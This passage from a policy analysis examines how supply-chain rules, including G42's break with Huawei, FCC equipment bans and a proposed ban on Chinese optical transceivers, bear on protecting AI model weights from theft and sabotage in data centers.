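| Monitoring of computing use | Nobody by name | Little, because copying takes almost no computing | Can reveal unauthorized training |
| Attacks by hired testers | The contractors, whom G42 paid | Depends on what they tested | Little |
| Common Operating Picture | US officials have praised the plan | Little | Its main purpose |

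The Common Operating Picture tracks the jobs that customers run, but a hostile switch could copy weights as they pass without starting a job. The system could also create a new weakness, because reporting on a cluster in real time requires a connection out of the building, which the operator would have to cap like any other.

Customer checks help a little with both problems. A Chinese company that rented G42's chips would get computing power but not the weights of another customer's model. It could still try to spy on other customers through side channels if it shared hardware with them.

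Other companies' weights are at stake along with G42's. According to *Microsoft’s $15.2B UAE investment turns Gulf State into test case*, Microsoft said it used its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own. Serving a model from those chips normally requires having its weights on site. The security of those weights depends more on how Microsoft encrypts them and controls the keys than on what G42 has agreed to report to Washington.

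Just Security warns that the July easing may also make weights harder to protect, because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. This is plausible, but the Commerce Department never published the earlier conditions in full, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the weights have lost. Diversion is the stronger argument against the easing. According to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), Chris McGuire, who led the White House's chip export policy under Biden, called the UAE a future "back door for China". The article notes that the rules do not stop a foreign client from renting the computing power remotely.

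### Huawei equipment outside the fence

Huawei continued to do business elsewhere in the UAE despite G42's break with it. The state-owned telecom company e& launched a 5G computing platform with Huawei in 2022, months after launching a similar one with Microsoft. In February 2024, e& signed another agreement with Huawei to make its networks and data centers more energy-efficient. The New Arab reported in 2025 that Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business were still active in the UAE.

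Huawei equipment in a public network is of little use for stealing weights if the data center encrypts all data before sending it out, though the equipment could still be used to observe traffic patterns or interrupt service. An operator can arrange a second connection through another carrier in case the first fails.

The boundary is less clear where e& has a role in the data centers. As of 2021 it owned 40 percent of Khazna, the company that builds Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. In October 2024 e& also announced a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon. The CSIS researchers could not tell from public statements whether Huawei's energy work for e& might affect data centers run by American companies. An owner's business with Huawei doesn't put Huawei equipment next to Microsoft's servers. But if Huawei equipment does return, it is likely to be in the energy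 systems, because buyers may not think of those as part of the computing system. Microsoft and Amazon should therefore ask who supplies and maintains the power and cooling systems at each site, and whether those suppliers have remote access.

Military attacks have been a more immediate sabotage risk in the Gulf than suspect components, and replacing Huawei's equipment does not protect against them. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026, and Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March.

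### Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, received the same approval as G42 in November 2025, for the same number of chips and under the same unpublished requirements. It had at least some of the chips by December. The July 2026 rule did not upgrade Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licenses, and the US government can attach security conditions to them. Formally, Humain now faces stricter US oversight than G42.

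Saudi Arabia has also kept its technology ties with China. The CSIS researchers cite growing joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, and a $400 million investment in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. These ties raise the question of who might gain access to Humain's chips, but they do not show that its data centers contain Chinese equipment. Microsoft staff watched the removal of G42's Huawei equipment, but no public account describes a similar outside check for Chinese equipment at Humain.

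In contrast to G42, Malaysia's government was leaning toward Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators for a national AI project worth about $494 million, *Bloomberg* reported in September 2026. Malaysia would be the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese accelerators over American ones, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). The number of chips was unclear, and Malaysia had signed nothing. The United States had warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere could violate its export rules.

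The plan would put Huawei's equipment at the center of the system, where it would handle the weights in plaintext. The measures G42 adopted against suspect hardware would not help much there. An American developer worried about Chinese espionage would have good reason to keep its secret weights off such a system.

Malaysia's own risk depends on which models it runs. If their weights are already public, Huawei could steal only the data of Malaysian users and any improvements made locally. Malaysia would depend on Huawei for firmware updates and spare parts, just as it would depend on an American supplier if it bought American accelerators. The American warning, as Stan describes it, concerns export law, not whether the chips are safe to use.

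## Would excluding suppliers by country protect the weights, and at what cost?

G42 gave up Huawei's equipment as part of a deal over chips. The US government pursues the same goal at home through regulation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the infrastructure behind American AI, including energy and telecom systems, to be free of adversaries' hardware and software, but it did not ban any product. Much of the work toward that goal has since fallen to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which decides which electronic devices companies may sell in the country.

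### The Covered List

Most digital devices emit some radio energy, so they must go through an FCC authorization procedure before sale. When the government judges that certain equipment poses an unacceptable security risk, the FCC puts it on the Covered List and stops authorizing new models of it, and nobody may import or market those models.

The FCC can add to the list only after a judgment by Congress, the Commerce Department, a national security agency or an interagency body with security expertise. These judgments used to be about particular companies, such as Huawei and ZTE. Since December 2025, the list has also covered whole categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones and routers.

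Until this summer, companies could still import and sell models that the FCC had authorized before it stopped approving listed equipment in 2022. The FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026), a notice released on June 26, banned these imports and sales for equipment that had been on the list since 2024 or earlier. Small businesses that sell security cameras objected, and one reported having $500,000 of stock from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision. The FCC replied that national security outweighed such losses and that buyers had alternatives.

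The notice does not affect equipment customers have already bought, so a Huawei switch already in an American data center can stay there. FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) welcomes the ban but points out that operators do not have to replace such equipment, even though the FCC considers it dangerous.

### Parts inside other companies' products

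A listed company's chips could also enter the country inside another brand's product. On July 22 the FCC (2026) voted to close what it called the "component part loophole". Its order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), bars authorization of a new device containing a "logic-bearing" part from a listed company if the FCC would have refused the device had that company made all of it. For example, the FCC would refuse an American brand's network switch with a Huawei processor because it would refuse a Huawei switch.

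A part is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second, or if it uses radio-frequency energy to process data. This covers almost every modern chip. Housings, cables, simple resistors and plain battery cells do not count, but a battery's management system probably does. The FCC mentions baseboard management controllers as parts that depend on logic.

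The order has four limits that matter for AI data centers:

- It applies only to parts from companies named on the list. Two scholars at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, had suggested covering every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. The FCC declined for now, citing a lack of evidence in the record and the practical difficulties.
- It covers hardware but not software or firmware. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticized the easing of chip exports to the UAE, had asked for both. The FCC said that a wider rule lacked support in the record and would be hard to enforce.
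- It affects only new authorizations. Companies can go on importing, selling and using devices that the FCC authorized earlier, unless another rule forbids it.
- It concerns communications equipment. A network switch clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that a server does.

Of these omissions, leaving out firmware is the most serious for the weights. A listed company could still write the firmware for a chip that another company makes. In the telecom disputes, the supplier's home state gained its advantage mostly through updates and maintenance after the sale.

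The FCC's reasoning also implies risks that its rule doesn't cover. The agency agreed with McGuire that a single actor anywhere in a chip's design or manufacture can introduce a defect, even if the company that assembles the finished device is not involved. If so, an unlisted Chinese factory is a risk too, and so is a Western factory with a recruited employee. The rule is better understood as a way to keep out a few companies the government already distrusts than as a test of whether a part is safe.

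The FCC's rules would have stopped foreign-made routers and drones already on the market from receiving security fixes, because an update counts as a change to a listed product. The FCC waived the rules for software and firmware updates until 2029, so owners of distrusted products will keep installing code from those products' manufacturers.

### The ban on optical transceivers

Optical transceivers are probably the most common Chinese parts in American AI data centers, and most of their makers are not on the list. The government has come close to banning them several times but has not done so.

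In February 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had shelved planned restrictions on Chinese equipment for data centers, along with other technology measures, ahead of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. In August, Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) cited four people who said that the FCC was working on a narrower measure, a ban on importing new models of Chinese transceivers, and that officials hoped to publish it by the end of the year. Shares in Innolight, one of China's two largest transceiver makers, fell by as much as 16 percent the next day.

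In mid-September the trade press reported that the FCC's curbs did not cover Chinese optical transceivers (Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*; Kwon, 2026, *Chinese optical transceivers left out of US rules*). According to Kwon, a Korean article that relies on the *South China Morning Post*, the FCC had completed its stricter rules for authorizing equipment, and the rules did not cover transceivers.

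This did not mean the government had dropped the ban. The rules Kwon describes appear to be those of the July order, which does not ban all Chinese transceivers. It would cover a Huawei transceiver, since the module contains digital logic, but not one from an unlisted company. The ban reported in August would be a separate addition to the list, and on November 10 Tom's Hardware still described it as under consideration. Microsoft had met officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council, and was lobbying against the ban with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group.

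No public FCC document appears to have imposed the ban by early December 2026. The government's other measures stood as follows.

| Measure | Status | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on importing and selling older models from listed companies | Adopted June 26 | Equipment already bought |
| Ban on new devices with logic-bearing parts from listed companies | Adopted July 22 | Firmware, unlisted companies and devices already authorized |
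| Ban on imports of new Chinese transceivers | Reported in drafting since August | Probably older models and installed modules |
| Ban on connecting with listed Chinese carriers | Proposed April 30 | Depends on the final text |
| Ban on Chinese carriers' direct access to US phone numbers | Adopted November 19 | Equipment in data centers |

The effect of a transceiver ban would depend heavily on its wording. The market research firm TrendForce, quoted by I-Connect007, noted in August that nobody outside the government knew how the FCC would define a "new model" or a "Chinese manufacturer". If the definition depends on where the factory is, a Chinese company could make its modules in another country, and Beijing would keep its power over the company. If it depends on the company's nationality, an American brand could keep using a Chinese factory, where someone could still tamper with the product.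 To remove both risks, a rule would have to cover both factory location and company nationality, which would exclude many more products. Industry officials told Politico that they were anxious about the ban's scope (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026, *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear*).

### How much of the supply is Chinese

Estimates of China's share range from 56 percent to about two thirds, partly because they measure different things.

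| Measure | Chinese share | Source of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output of optical modules | 56 percent | TrendForce |
| Revenue from transceivers for data communications, 2025 | About 60 percent | Counterpoint Research |
| Transceivers shipped worldwide, 2025 | About two thirds | Counterpoint Research |
| Places among the ten largest makers | Seven of ten | LightCounting |

The Foundation for American Innovation counts eight Chinese companies among the ten largest module manufacturers, so sources disagree even on this simple count. None of these figures gives the Chinese share of the modules in American AI clusters, which a regulator would most need to know. They do show that other manufacturers could not quickly take over the whole market. TrendForce expects American customers to struggle to end their reliance on Chinese modules in the short term.

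Chinese and foreign manufacturers depend on each other for parts. Chinese manufacturers buy some of their most advanced optical parts abroad, as Kwon notes, and much of their signal processing comes from American chip companies. But Cignal AI's *FCC ban on new Chinese optical modules* (2026), an industry analyst's case against the ban, notes that module makers everywhere rely on China for packaging, substrates and passive components. China could also restrict exports of materials used in high-end lasers and of optical isolators, which stop light from reflecting back into the laser. Cignal AI compares this mutual dependence to mutually assured destruction. A buyer who switches to an American module may therefore still depend on China for supply, even if the risk of a Chinese implant is lower.

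### The case on delay and cost

Transceivers are cheap compared with the accelerators they connect, so a shortage would matter more than their price. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research warned that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft would face higher costs and that their accelerators would sit idle more often (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*). A cluster missing a tenth of its optical links would lose more than a tenth of its speed, because its processors work in step. Microsoft is building 35 data centers in the United States and plans 134 more. The trade group says a ban could halt construction.

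These companies have an interest in avoiding the ban, and "a halt" is probably an exaggeration if older models remain on sale. But the US Army has made a similar complaint about its own projects. In Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026), a senior official objects to two congressional proposals to limit Chinese equipment in defense data centers, because American industry does not yet make some of the necessary components. The official spoke anonymously, and the Army is not neutral either, since it wants private companies to build on its bases. Still, the Army has stronger reasons than Microsoft to worry about Chinese equipment, which makes its warning about shortages more persuasive.

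Cignal AI also disputes the security argument. Officials had told Reuters that they wanted to avoid another Huawei, whose equipment had become deeply embedded in American networks. Cignal AI calls the comparison spurious because a transceiver, unlike Huawei's telecom equipment, has no management connection to the outside. This is a good argument about espionage, since Huawei's access at KPN came from managing the network, but it is weaker for sabotage because a module could fail on a preset date without receiving a command.

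A gradual ban would cost less than a sudden one because other manufacturers would have time to build factories, but it would protect less in the meantime. Reuters reported that the draft covered only new models, which suggests that buyers could keep ordering the Chinese modules now on sale. The ban would then mostly affect the next generation of faster modules, which would need new designs anyway.

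### Chinese carriers in American data centers

The FCC has more direct evidence about Chinese equipment in data centers from its dealings with China's state-owned phone companies. In 2019 it refused to let China Mobile's US subsidiary offer international phone service, and it revoked the permissions of China Telecom's subsidiary in 2021 and China Unicom's in 2022. It found that the Chinese government could exploit and control the subsidiaries.

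These decisions covered the sale of regulated services and did not require the companies to remove equipment or stop selling unregulated services, such as internet connections for businesses. In 2025, China Telecom's US subsidiary told Congress that it had network equipment at ten sites in seven metropolitan areas, including Chicago, San Jose and Ashburn, Virginia. One of its employees testified that about a quarter of its US transmission equipment still came from Huawei. China Mobile's subsidiary listed connection points in 27 US facilities.

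Companies connect their networks to each other in many of these facilities. A carrier rents a locked cage, installs its own routers and runs cables to other tenants that want to exchange traffic. The routers can read or divert traffic that reaches them, but they have no access to a server in the next cage. The FCC has found that China Telecom's network misrouted large amounts of American traffic, sometimes including government traffic and often for months. Misrouting can be accidental, and the finding does not show that anyone read the data.

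Model weights are therefore less exposed than the phrase "Chinese equipment in American data centers" suggests. There is no public evidence that any of these routers is inside an AI training cluster, and encryption on outside links would limit a carrier to observing or interrupting traffic, as with Huawei's equipment in the UAE's public networks.

In *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), adopted on April 30, the FCC proposes to end the automatic permission that companies on its national security list and their affiliates have to offer interstate phone service. It also asks whether to forbid American carriers from connecting with these companies, and whether the ban should cover data centers and connection points that the listed companies own or operate. American law normally requires telecom carriers to connect with one another. The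 FCC tentatively concludes that this duty does not extend to companies it has excluded on security grounds, and that connecting with them would be an unreasonable practice. Its legal authority over internet services is less certain because the automatic permission generally covers only traditional telecom service.

China Unicom's subsidiary objected in June. *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, reports its argument that the Chinese carriers are the main gateways for traffic between the two countries and that a blanket ban would "fundamentally fracture" part of the world's network. An American telecom trade group also objected, so the practical difficulties are more than an excuse from a company trying to stay. The FCC asked about exempting certain connection points, which would reduce the disruption but leave some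 of the equipment in place.

Congress may go further with Representative Pat Harrigan's Digital Infrastructure Act, which would bar high-risk carriers from owning or operating data centers in the United States and from selling cloud services to American customers. Scott (2026) reports in *Banned Chinese Telecoms Still Hold Data Center Footholds, Prompting $1M-A-Day Penalty Bill* that a continuing violation would cost $1 million a day, and that the penalties would also apply to affiliates and American business partners. Companies could get a temporary exemption. Harrigan says frontier AI labs were among the companies that raised the problem with him. He expects the bill to carry over to the new Congress in January.

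In November, the FCC did bar the Chinese carriers from direct access to US phone numbers, to curb robocalls and Chinese espionage (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). The ban has no direct effect on data center equipment. *China slams US ban on its telecoms' access to American phone numbers* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington withdraw the ban and threatened countermeasures. A ban on one of China's major exports to AI data centers would probably bring a stronger response than this rule about phone numbers did.

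### Europe's proposal and China's own exclusions

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed letting the EU identify countries that pose a cybersecurity risk and exclude high-risk suppliers based there from critical sectors. Mobile operators would have three years after the publication of a supplier list to remove the most important components. Unlike the American rules, the proposal would force operators to remove equipment they already use. It needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Huawei objected that the EU would judge suppliers by their country of origin instead of by evidence and technical standards.

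China applies similar reasoning to American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator said American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown functions in NVIDIA's chips. It also cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them in would give hackers a way to attack every customer.

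The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, just as the US government has published none about transceivers. NVIDIA's denial is weak evidence by itself, since a company under a secret order would have to say the same thing. The congressional proposals gave Chinese buyers good reason to worry about future chips, but they were not evidence that the H20 had such a function.

In November 2025, Reuters reported that China had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. China also wants to build up its own chip industry, so security was probably not the only motive. The United States has similarly mixed motives for its restrictions, which protect domestic manufacturers from Chinese competition.

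China's exclusion of foreign accelerators does more to protect weights than a U.S. exclusion of foreign transceivers would, because encryption can protect weights from a hostile transceiver but not from a hostile accelerator. But China is giving up access to some of the best accelerators, a far greater sacrifice than the United States would make by changing its transceivers.

### What a ban changes for a thief

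A thief must gain a foothold, reach the weights, get a copy out, and stay undetected long enough to finish. The table assumes a complete ban on Chinese equipment in an American data center, which is much stricter than anything the US government has adopted.

| What the thief needs | What the ban would remove | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A foothold | Implants and hostile updates from Chinese manufacturers | Tampering in transit, accidental flaws, recruited employees |
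| Access to plaintext weights or keys | Chinese devices that could read them directly | Compromised devices of any other make |
| A way out | Chinese carriers' connections | Every other outside connection, and portable drives |
| Secrecy | Very little | Poor records and weak monitoring |

A ban on Chinese equipment would mainly remove the Chinese state's advantage over other attackers in gaining a foothold. That protection would be worth having, particularly for network cards, switches and management controllers. But the Salt Typhoon intruders got into telecom networks through known flaws in Western devices, so such a ban would not have stopped them.

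A partial ban reduces risk much less than its share of the equipment suggests. If 60 percent of the 18,500 transceivers in a large cluster are Chinese and the operator replaces five sixths of those, the Chinese share falls to 10 percent, but 1,850 modules remain. An attacker trying to steal the weights may need only one in the right place, so the last few replacements can matter as much as the first thousands. An operator who can't replace everything would do better to start with the devices between the storage system and the outside connection.

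The damage from sabotage, unlike the damage from theft, depends on how many parts fail. If 10 percent of the links fail together instead of 60 percent, the operator has a better chance of repairing the cluster from its spares, so replacing only some of the supplier's transceivers still helps. Limiting sabotage is the strongest argument for a transceiver ban, stronger than preventing weight theft.

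A badly timed ban on Chinese transceivers would certainly delay some AI projects by making transceivers scarce, and China could worsen the shortage by withholding materials. Those delays have to be weighed against the risk that a saboteur might delay an American project by disabling its transceivers. Waiting to impose the ban until other manufacturers had enough capacity would avoid most of the shortage, but operators would keep buying Chinese modules in the meantime.
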